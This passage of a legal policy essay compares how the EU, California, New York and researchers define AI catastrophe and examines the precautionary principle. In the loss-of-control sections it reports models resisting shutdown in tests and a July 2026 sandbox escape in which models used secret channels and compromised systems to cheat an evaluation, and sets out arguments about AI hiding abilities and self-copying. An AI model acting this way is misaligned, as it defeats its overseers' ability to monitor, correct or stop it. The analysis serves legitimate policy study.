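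A code of practice from July 2025 makes the duties more concrete. It singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources. Companies that sign the code must analyse this risk for each covered model, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

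The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act and show that they do by other means. The EU thus treats loss of control as a routine compliance matter and has not had to decide whether it could cause extinction. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's supervision. The act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

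### California's two bills

California first attempted a stricter law, SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Its definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other comparably grave threats to public safety also counted. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

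The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing it if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

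Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Unlike the researchers' definitions, this one sets a minimum standard of likelihood, "foreseeable and material," though not a numerical one.

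The incident must also take one of these forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form elsewhere.

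The California legislature lowered the threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50 while debating the bill, according to two committee analyses for the State Assembly. The earlier draft also required outside auditors, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but lawmakers dropped that requirement before passing the law.

Like SB 1047, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million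 per violation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures. A company that breaks a strict framework therefore faces more legal risk than one that follows a weak framework.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it does so outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is therefore unclear whether developers would have to report an escape during testing like that of OpenAI's model in July 2026. If nobody was hurt, that would depend on how the model got out and what the test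 was for.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 set its harm threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced a test based on computing costs with the $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains.

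Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It removes the prohibition on deployment but keeps a duty, as in California, to publish and follow a safety framework. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

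The law goes no further than California's in its definition, but the final text does add other requirements. The New York Law Journal (2025) understated these when it judged that the law went no further in substance. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes some of the differences from California as "a marked departure".

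### The thresholds compared

| Law | Status, December 2026 | Minimum harm | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US act of 2022 | In force | Significant harm to civilisation worldwide; no figure | Reporting dates | Officials assess risks and plan |
| EU AI Act | In force | Significant impact on the EU market; no figure | Model, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test, mitigate, secure, report |
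| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | "Mass casualties", or $500 million for some harms | Model above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Shutdown ability; no release at unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Model above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents in 15 days |
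| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar, plus disclosure filing; report incidents in 72 hours |

California's threshold for a catastrophe, 51 people, is the lowest of these. A global catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would kill about 830 million, roughly 16 million times as many. Bostrom and Cirkovic's older threshold of 10 million deaths is nearly 200,000 times California's. They considered an earthquake that killed 10,000 people too small to count, but it would exceed California's threshold almost 200 times over. The financial gap is smaller. Their $10 trillion pandemic would cost 10,000 times California's $1 billion threshold.

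These ratios understate the difference, because California and New York also count serious injuries, so an incident could be legally catastrophic without killing anyone. Even a very large loss can fall below the financial threshold. Willis and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a fault in its new software. That is less than half of California's threshold, and New York's law does not count a fall in the value of shares.

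### What a low threshold gains and loses

A low threshold lets regulators act before a disaster. Engineers can test whether a model gives expert help with a nerve agent that could kill 51 people, and an attorney general can show that a company failed to publish its assessment. Neither has to prove that the model could kill 830 million people, which no experiment could establish. The World Health Organization's emergency rules, which set no minimum death toll, also allow early action.

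The low threshold makes more sense given the types of incidents it covers. Engineered pathogens and models that evade control are among the ways researchers think AI could kill very large numbers of people. A developer that finds and fixes such a danger when it threatens dozens of people may also prevent a version that threatens millions. This argument is weaker for a chemical attack on a single building, which meets the same threshold but has no obvious way to escalate.

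California's law puts 51 casualties and 830 million in the same category. Its definition doesn't require developers to take more care as the possible toll rises, although the legislature stated its intent that care should be proportional to the scale of foreseeable risks. The penalties don't rise with the possible toll either. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a much smaller share for the leading ones. A fine of that size may encourage companies to file paperwork on time, but it is unlikely to persuade one to give up a profitable model.

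There is also little evidence yet on whether such laws reduce the risk. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 US-based experts on which legal and policy measures were most promising, because they considered the measures' effectiveness uncertain. Expert judgement is a reasonable substitute for evidence of results while the laws are this new, but it cannot show that a disclosure rule has prevented harm.

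### Whether national laws can shape international law

International courts use national legislation as evidence of customary international law. In *Jurisdictional Immunities* (2012), the International Court of Justice examined national statutes and court decisions to determine when one state's courts must refuse to hear claims against another state. Those statutes concerned relations between states, so they were good evidence of what governments believed international law required.

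The AI statutes are weaker evidence that legislatures believe international law obliges them to act. California's legislature justified SB 53 by the need for transparency, public trust and timely information, without mentioning any duty to other countries. The US act of 2022 calls for partnerships with allies on disaster relief, but as a matter of planning. A legislature can protect its own residents for its own reasons without accepting that international law requires it to.

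American practice is also inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't repeal those laws, since only Congress or the courts can displace them. But under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on custom, a state's practice may be given less weight when it varies, and two state laws would be hard to present as the position of the United States while the federal government opposes such laws.

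Parallel laws could instead contribute to a general principle of law, the third source in Article 38, if enough legal systems shared a rule. The thresholds differ too much for that, but the duties are more alike. The EU, California and New York all require developers of the most capable models to assess grave risks and report serious incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires risk assessment and mitigation for systems above a computing threshold. A general principle would still need support from many more legal systems.

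For now, the laws are more useful as evidence of what a careful government can do. A state with a large AI industry that required no risk assessments or incident reports could not easily argue that such measures were impractical when other governments already enforced them. Treaty negotiators could also borrow the laws' wording, as New York did from California, but they would have to decide whether other states should have a say in preventing a catastrophe with as few as 51 casualties.

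## Do AI catastrophe scenarios fit the definitions?

If someone used AI to design a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, the pandemic would count as a global catastrophe under almost any of the researchers' definitions. Some definitions treat a permanent loss of human control over AI as an existential catastrophe, but others exclude it because people might survive it. Whether a scenario fits depends on how widespread and severe the damage is, whether it is permanent, whether AI caused it, and how likely the scenario is. Researchers disagree most about cause and likelihood.

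### AI as a future risk

Wilson, who proposed a treaty on emerging technologies in 2013, classified AI as both a global catastrophic risk and an existential risk, but a future one. Wilson thought the technology was nowhere near a dangerous level. Its recent achievements included a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and a Google car that had driven itself for 140,000 miles. Wilson considered bioengineering an immediate risk. Scientists had engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread readily among ferrets in 2011, and amateurs could order custom DNA over the internet.

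Wilson described several ways AI might eventually cause a catastrophe. Errors or viruses could disable systems that managed nuclear weapons or transport. A highly intelligent system could pursue goals that conflicted with human interests, or compete with people for scarce resources. People might even choose to end the species by transferring themselves into machines. Wilson concluded that AI clearly posed both a global catastrophic and an existential risk, even if the chance of catastrophe was "enormously low".

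That conclusion is easy to reach when the definitions set no minimum probability. Wilson was more careful about severity elsewhere in the paper, arguing that toxic nanomaterials in consumer goods might be a global catastrophic risk but probably not an existential one, since they were unlikely to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The paper doesn't classify its AI scenarios this way, although a transport failure would be far less severe than a machine exterminating humanity.

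The contrast between an immediate biological risk and a future AI risk is also out of date, because AI may now add to the biological risk, as the UN's scientific panel has warned. A government that accepts Wilson's case for regulating bioengineering immediately therefore has some reason to regulate AI now, whatever it thinks about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task).

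### How people could lose control

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) divides the danger from advanced AI into two problems. The control problem is how people can keep the ability to correct or stop a system more intelligent than they are. The alignment problem is how to make the system act as people intend. An instruction that looks harmless may go wrong if a system follows it literally. Bostrom's example is a machine told to make paper clips, which turns everything within reach, including people, into paper clips.

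Another of Bostrom's arguments connects the two problems. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its original goal, becomes more capable and acquires more resources. A sufficiently capable system might therefore resist shutdown without malice, because it couldn't finish its task once somebody switched it off. It might hide its abilities, or copy itself to computers around the world so that no single switch would stop it. Druzin and colleagues accept that none of this is certain, and that AI's progress might slow before any system became so powerful.

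Druzin and colleagues combine the two problems, misalignment and loss of control, in a table of four outcomes and treat only the loss of control of a misaligned system as catastrophic. People who keep control can correct a misaligned system, and an aligned system goes on acting in people's interests even if they lose control of it. They consider losing control of an aligned system far from ideal, because humanity would lose much of its agency, but not catastrophic. Ord might well disagree, because if people could never again choose their own course, humanity would arguably have lost much of its long-term potential, however comfortable they were.

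Deliberate misuse has no obvious place in the table. If a terrorist uses a model to design a deadlier virus, the user is in control and the system is doing what the user intended. The scheme was built for accidents, so a legal definition based on it would need a separate provision for misuse, like the one in California's law.

When Wilson wrote, the case that humans could lose control of AI was almost entirely theoretical. There is now some evidence from real systems, including the laboratory tests in which models resisted shutdown. Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026) gives further details of the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models from their sandbox, or isolated test environment. The models communicated over secret channels and compromised Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. This is close to what the argument about intermediate goals predicts, since the barriers stood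 between the models and their target. China's internet regulator has also warned about advanced models escaping from sandboxes.

These findings show that people can temporarily lose control of a system, even one that isn't superintelligent. They are much weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently. Researchers often design laboratory tests to provoke bad behaviour, and in July the models broke into one company's systems, which falls far short of making themselves permanently impossible to stop.

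None of the definitions requires a system to have a mind or a wish to harm anyone. Druzin and colleagues compare AI to a runaway train, which is dangerous although it isn't alive. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that the panic over "rogue synthetic minds" misdirects public concern and distorts policy. That is a fair warning about the language people use to describe AI catastrophes, but the definitions don't depend on that language.

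### Scope, severity and permanence

Global scope is the easiest element to satisfy. Wilson, following Bostrom and Cirkovic, requires an event to affect several parts of the world, but not necessarily all of it. Software can cross borders in seconds, and hospitals, banks and power companies in many countries may come to rely on the same few models, so a single fault or attack could meet this requirement. Many AI accidents would still be local, such as the failure of one city's traffic system.

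*Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson 2023), a doctoral thesis on legal responses to existential risk, counts a risk as existential only if it threatens the premature extinction of humanity. A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would not qualify if the survivors could eventually recover. For a global catastrophe, the thesis adopts a threshold of deaths of about 10% of the world's population, or comparable damage. This threshold can be hard to apply because estimates of deaths vary. Arvidsson cites one estimate that the Black Death killed 9.7% of the people then alive and another of between 11% and 17%, so whether it meets the 10% threshold depends on which estimate a court accepts.

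Arvidsson defines "humanity" as all intelligent life that originated on Earth, human or not, so that it doesn't count as a catastrophe if people evolve or change themselves into something new. However, a superintelligent machine might also count as intelligent life from Earth. If it killed every human being and carried on alone, "humanity" would, read literally, have survived. Arvidsson surely doesn't intend this, since the thesis discusses an AI takeover as a possible existential risk. But Bostrom's definitions use almost the same phrase, and a treaty drafter who copied it would give states room to argue that the worst AI scenario falls outside the treaty. The US act of 2022 avoids the problem by referring to "human extinction".

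Permanence is harder to establish. Druzin and colleagues argue that humanity may have only one chance to get control of AI right, because a system that escaped control might prevent people from ever regaining it. With climate change, governments can correct at least some mistakes as they go. But the claim that a loss of control would be permanent is a prediction about a contest between people and machines that nobody has observed. Even after losing control, people could not be sure that the loss would last, as Greaves argues about dictatorships.

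Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that superintelligence would transform society by itself. They expect AI to be transformative, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the pace of progress in capabilities. They also want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central to managing AI risks. In 2025, two of them argued against treating AI as something like a separate species in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control.

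*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) sets out the opposing view that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Williams, who thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view, points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and scale. The speed hardly matters for the definitions, because an existential catastrophe can unfold over any length of time. If people lost control of AI over fifty years, the loss could be as permanent as if it had taken a week. A slower process would give governments more chances to intervene, so the argument of Kapoor and colleagues is mainly a reason to think a catastrophe less likely, and a weaker reason to think that one would not meet the definitions.

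### Whether AI would be the cause

The UN briefing note calls AI a "transformative process" that can worsen other hazards, and RAND's assessment for the US government describes it as an amplifier. On this view, an AI catastrophe might be a nuclear war or a pandemic that AI contributed to.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, found some support for this in their study of weapons. They defined a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions within minutes to several years. This threshold is a tenth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 million and, unlike the 10% definition, has a time limit. They then considered whether swarms of autonomous drones could kill that many people.

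By one estimate, a drone attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. This assumes that small drones cost $100 each, that half of them fail, and that delivery doubles the total cost. At the same rates, and if every casualty died, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million. Killing 10% of humanity would take about 1.7 billion drones and $330 billion.

Maas and colleagues judged that drone swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, partly because, according to a 2019 forecast, the world's armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. That forecast was far too low. Ukraine alone now makes millions of drones a year, although most still depend on human pilots. Production is therefore a much smaller obstacle to killing a million people than it seemed in 2023, but it remains an enormous obstacle to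 killing 830 million. Maas and colleagues thought a global catastrophe was more likely to come from using AI in or around nuclear weapons systems, where it could make escalation more likely.

Calling AI an amplifier doesn't exclude it from the researchers' definitions, which mostly concern outcomes rather than causes. The nuclear strike after a false alarm in RAND's example would be both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe, since nobody would have fired the missiles without the false alarm. A law on AI catastrophe, however, needs to specify how much AI must contribute, because electricity and the internet also play some part in most modern disasters. California's requirement that a model "materially contribute" is one possible standard.

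Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which first appeared in 2018, would classify risks on a different basis. They object that Bostrom's scheme sorts risks by scope and severity and so gives little idea of their sources or complexity. They propose a formula instead:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the contact between the two. In a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, the malicious software is the hazard, a lack of backup generators in hospitals is a vulnerability, and the number of hospitals on the grid is part of the exposure. The formula implies that reducing any one factor reduces the risk, although nobody could put reliable numbers into it.

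Applied to AI, this approach covers much more than superintelligence. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but might also help a totalitarian regime repress people or undermine deterrence by exposing nuclear forces that their owners had thought secure. Automated propaganda and unemployment could contribute indirectly by making governments less able to cooperate against other dangers.

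The approach is useful for prevention, because a government can install backup generators without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible. But it would be too broad as a legal category. Liu and colleagues' list of AI's indirect threats to humanity includes the rushed and counterproductive regulation that anxiety about AI could cause. If the category covers both a badly drafted AI law and a runaway machine, officials have no workable way to decide what falls outside it.

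### What the published odds measure

Several prominent people in AI have published estimates of the chance that it will destroy humanity. Gunitsky, a political scientist, lists some that circulated in September 2026: 10% from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Gunitsky argues that giving such figures confuses risk with uncertainty. The distribution of possible outcomes is known for a lottery, but there are no past cases from which to construct one for human extinction, so the percentages express each speaker's confidence. Gunitsky concludes that the numbers look more precise than they are, not that the danger is unreal.

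Arvidsson explains that history can't provide better figures. For natural hazards, Ord notes that our species has survived for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. It probably would not have lasted that long if natural extinction were likely in any one century, so Ord roughly estimates the risk at between zero and 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) per century. This method doesn't work for human-made dangers, which Ord dates from the first atomic test in 1945. Humanity has survived them for less than a century, and advanced AI for even less time, which is consistent with almost any level of risk.

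Published odds can also change meaning when other writers repeat them. The astronomer Martin Rees gave roughly even odds that present-day civilisation would survive the century, but Wilson reports this as a 50% chance of human extinction before the 22nd century. A civilisation can fall without everyone dying. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. These researchers were agreeing that such a catastrophe could happen, not estimating how likely it is. A catastrophe on that scale would also not necessarily cause extinction. Arvidsson notes research suggesting that even a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks the sun, would be unlikely to kill everyone.

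Arvidsson uses a formula from the risk researcher Seth Baum to separate these questions. The probability of an existential catastrophe is P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability of an initial event and P2 is the probability that the event causes enough harm to count. For climate change, P1 is close to 1 because warming is already happening, so the uncertainty is about P2. For an AI takeover, both probabilities are uncertain.

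The choice of definition changes P2. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening, and that it would have a 30% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of either killing everyone or permanently destroying humanity's potential. The existential risk is then 3% on Arvidsson's definition and 8% on Ord's, so two experts could give different answers while agreeing on every fact about AI.

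Courts have already faced a dispute of this kind, over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, and asked courts in the United States and Europe to stop it. All of them refused. A US appeals court found that the claim showed at most "potential adverse consequences", which fell short of the required credible threat of harm. According to Wilson, estimates of the risk from outside the project ranged from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 10,000, and the judges lacked the scientific expertise to choose between them.

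Arvidsson proposes leaving the probability aside and examining how reliable the risk assessment is. A reviewer would ask who made it, what might have biased them and whether they relied on flawed or incomplete information. CERN, which runs the collider, produced almost all of the safety reports on it, and AI companies likewise do much of the safety testing of their own models. Such a review could show that nobody had assessed an AI system properly, but not how dangerous the system was.

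The researchers' definitions cover any real possibility of catastrophe, so AI qualifies whether the probability is 20% or 0.001%. The probability does matter under California's law, which requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, and it may affect what states must do under the precautionary principle.

### Three hypothetical catastrophes

Suppose first that criminals use an AI model to attack power grids and hospitals in a dozen countries, and 5,000 people die. The scope is global, but Bostrom and Cirkovic considered even 10,000 deaths too few for a global catastrophe. They would still call it one if the economic losses reached $10 trillion. The attack is far below the thresholds of Maas and colleagues and of the UN briefing note.

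The death toll is about 100 times California's threshold, but the state's law covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If the criminals directed every step, the attack might not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The draft disaster treaty would probably apply either way.

If someone used AI to design a virus that killed 830 million people, or 10% of humanity, within two years, the pandemic would count as a global catastrophe for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Maas and colleagues, Stauffer and colleagues, and Arvidsson. It would not reach the 25% threshold that Kemp's group proposed. Bostrom elsewhere uses the term "civilizational devastation". An online summary of that work, *civilizational vulnerabilities*, gives the threshold as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts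 over a decade. The pandemic would kill too few people to meet the first test, but it might meet the second.

This pandemic would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity could recover, but the virus may still have been an existential risk. Nobody could have known before the outbreak that it would stop at 10%. If the virus had a real chance of killing everyone, it met the definition of an existential risk at that point. Laws meant to prevent catastrophes have to address the outcomes that are possible beforehand. The designer's purpose could matter too. California's law covers expert-level help with a biological weapon, so it might not cover a virus that a vaccine laboratory designed with AI and released by accident.

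In the third case, governments, armies and companies hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until people can no longer change the systems or switch them off. Few people die and daily life continues, but humanity never regains control. Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe would include this if it destroyed humanity's long-term potential. Arvidsson's definition and the US act's would not, because humanity survives. For Druzin and colleagues, the answer would depend on whether the systems were acting in people's interests.

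Under the UN briefing note, a loss of control over AI may be neither a global catastrophic nor an existential risk if recovery is impossible but society hasn't collapsed. California's law would apply only if the loss of control also caused enough casualties or damage to meet its threshold, whereas the EU's code of practice doesn't require any deaths.

The table compares the three cases, on the assumption that each law otherwise applies to the model and the people involved.

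| Definition | Cyberattack, 5,000 deaths | Pandemic, 10% of humanity | Permanent loss of control, few deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | Only if losses reach about $10 trillion | Yes | Only if well-being suffers seriously |
| Global catastrophe (Maas and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
| Global catastrophe (Stauffer and colleagues) | No | Yes | Probably not, as recovery is impossible |
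| Existential catastrophe (Stauffer and colleagues) | No | No | Not if society keeps functioning |
| Existential catastrophe (Arvidsson) | No | No | No |
| Existential catastrophe (Ord) | No | No | Yes, if it destroys humanity's potential |
| Global catastrophic risk (US act) | No | Yes | Arguably, as a setback to civilisation |
| Existential risk (US act) | No | No | No |
| Catastrophic risk (California and New York) | Only if AI acted without meaningful oversight | Yes, if AI gave expert help with a weapon | Only with over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
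| Systemic risk (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disaster (draft treaty) | Probably | Yes | No |

Only the EU's category clearly covers all three scenarios, and it is broad enough to include many harms that are not catastrophic. A treaty limited to the gravest dangers could leave out the cyberattack and use a death threshold to cover the pandemic. It would have to list permanent loss of control separately, because no death threshold would reliably include it.

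## Does the precautionary principle oblige states to act on an uncertain AI threat?

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin and colleagues argue that this principle already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The case law supports a weaker conclusion, that precaution can justify strict regulation and raise the standard of care under a duty a state already has. The leading cases don't treat precaution as a free-standing duty to regulate technology.

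### The argument for a duty

The most influential wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. It applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage", and provides that a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The declaration is not binding, but states have put similar language into treaties on subjects including climate change, fish stocks and biodiversity.

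Druzin and colleagues' argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Scientists disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, and nobody can rule it out.
2. Extinction would be serious and irreversible, so under Principle 15 the lack of certainty is no excuse for delay.
3. The principle has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies, so it covers AI.
4. It is now a general principle of international law, and it requires states to act.
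5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The argument applies this duty through the human right to life, which raises separate legal questions. The conclusion follows if the earlier steps are true, but the third and fourth are hard to defend.

### Whether disputed science is enough

Scientists may agree that a risk exists, agree that it is possible without knowing how likely it is, or disagree about whether there is any threat at all. Druzin and colleagues place extinction by AI in the last group and argue that the precautionary principle applies even in such cases. Chamber of Progress, an American technology industry group, drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, complaining that California's SB 1047 would force developers to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats".

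International judges have acted while scientists disagreed. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) heard a dispute between Japan, Australia and New Zealand over southern bluefin tuna. The tribunal could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but still found that the stock needed urgent protection.

The tribunal's seabed chamber later supplied a test for such cases. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) concerns states that sponsor companies exploring for minerals on the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters. The chamber advised that a sponsoring state must take precautions even if the evidence is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregards such risks fails in its duty of due diligence.

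Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on alarm among AI experts as evidence that the threat is serious enough. Alarm is fairly weak evidence, since it is based on belief rather than observation. The case is stronger now that models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests and escaped from a test environment. These incidents plausibly indicate that developers can lose control of a system, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. A court could accept the danger of losing control and remain unconvinced about extinction. That might make little practical difference, since testing and containment are sensible precautions against both.

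Under European Union law, too, authorities may not base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical risk. An EU court said so in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), but it upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed because there was some scientific support for the danger. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a case about electronic cigarettes, the EU's highest court expected legislators to act once they knew of serious scientific information alleging potential health risks from a relatively new product. Wilson's largely theoretical 2013 case against AI might have failed these tests. Today's evidence on loss of control would probably pass them, but the evidence on extinction might not.

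Druzin and colleagues compare AI with climate change as it looked in the early 1990s. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, Robert van Lierop, told climate negotiators that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison shows why delay can be dangerous, but the evidence for climate change was stronger. Negotiators already had the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, with emissions data and physical models of warming. No comparable model describes how an AI system would cause extinction.

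The law of the sea tribunal returned to precaution in an advisory opinion on greenhouse gases, stating that "scientific certainty is not required" when states decide how to protect the sea from these emissions (ITLOS, 2024). But the tribunal relied on IPCC reports that showed a high risk of severe harm, so it hardly needed precaution to reach its result. The 2011 opinion is a closer precedent for AI because it concerned an industry still at the exploration stage, whose effects were much less certain.

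### Whether the principle reaches beyond the environment

Principle 15 begins with "In order to protect the environment" and ends with "environmental degradation". Both phrases limit it to environmental harm, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber pointed out the second limit in 2011. To apply the principle to AI, Druzin and colleagues therefore have to show that it now extends beyond its original wording.

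The view that the precautionary principle applies beyond environmental harm has some support. States have adopted precautionary rules on toxic chemicals and genetically modified organisms, and a World Trade Organization agreement lets governments take provisional food-safety measures when the evidence is insufficient. The Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns, so on this view precaution should protect people as well as the environment. In a non-binding 2017 resolution, the European Parliament also called for safety evaluations of AI and robots in line with the precautionary principle.

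The clearest judicial support comes from *Artegodan* (2002), a case about appetite-suppressing drugs that the European Commission had ordered off the market. An EU court held that the principle protects health and consumer safety as well as the environment, in every area of the EU's activity. The court derived this from the EU's treaties, which bind only member states. Although the principle applied in full, the Commission still had to support its decision, and the drug companies won in part because it had no new scientific evidence to justify withdrawing the products.

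WTO judges have been more reluctant to recognise precaution as a general rule of international law. In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Europe argued that precaution had become such a rule. The WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide the point, saying that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". It added that precaution could not override the ordinary reading of the trade agreement, which required a risk assessment, and Europe lost. In the *Biotech* case (2006), about European delays in approving genetically modified crops, a WTO panel found that the principle's status was still debated and that no international court had settled it.

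Druzin and colleagues acknowledge both rulings in their footnotes. They also cite a 2007 article by the lawyer Arie Trouwborst, who wrote that the principle's reach in general international law "is restricted to the environment". Elsewhere they use the same article to show that precaution is mandatory, quoting Trouwborst's argument that states "must" act on reasonable grounds for concern. But he was describing a duty to prevent environmental harm, so his article supports the fourth step of their argument but undermines the third.

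These authorities are old, and the two WTO rulings left the question open, so states and courts could have extended the principle since then. However, the law of the sea tribunal's later opinions concern the marine environment, and the International Court of Justice's later opinion concerns the climate. Where states have gone beyond the environment, they have generally done so by treaty and for a named hazard, such as a class of chemicals. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration stressed the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to AI, which suggests they did not believe precaution already bound them.

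Druzin and colleagues could reply that the principle isn't limited to particular hazards. Its rationale is that some kinds of harm can't be undone, and this applies to a runaway AI system at least as well as to a polluted river. That is a good reason for states to extend the principle to AI, and it might persuade a court to do so, but it doesn't show that states have already extended it.

The analogy with pollution may also be weaker than it looks. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argues that AI, bioengineering and autonomous cyber systems transform the conditions under which harm occurs and lawyers can attribute responsibility for it. An inspector can measure what a factory discharges into a river, but a model's dangerous abilities may stay hidden until someone finds how to elicit them, and copies may by then be running in many countries. This makes precaution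 more attractive as a policy but harder to apply through rules that lawyers developed for factory pollution.

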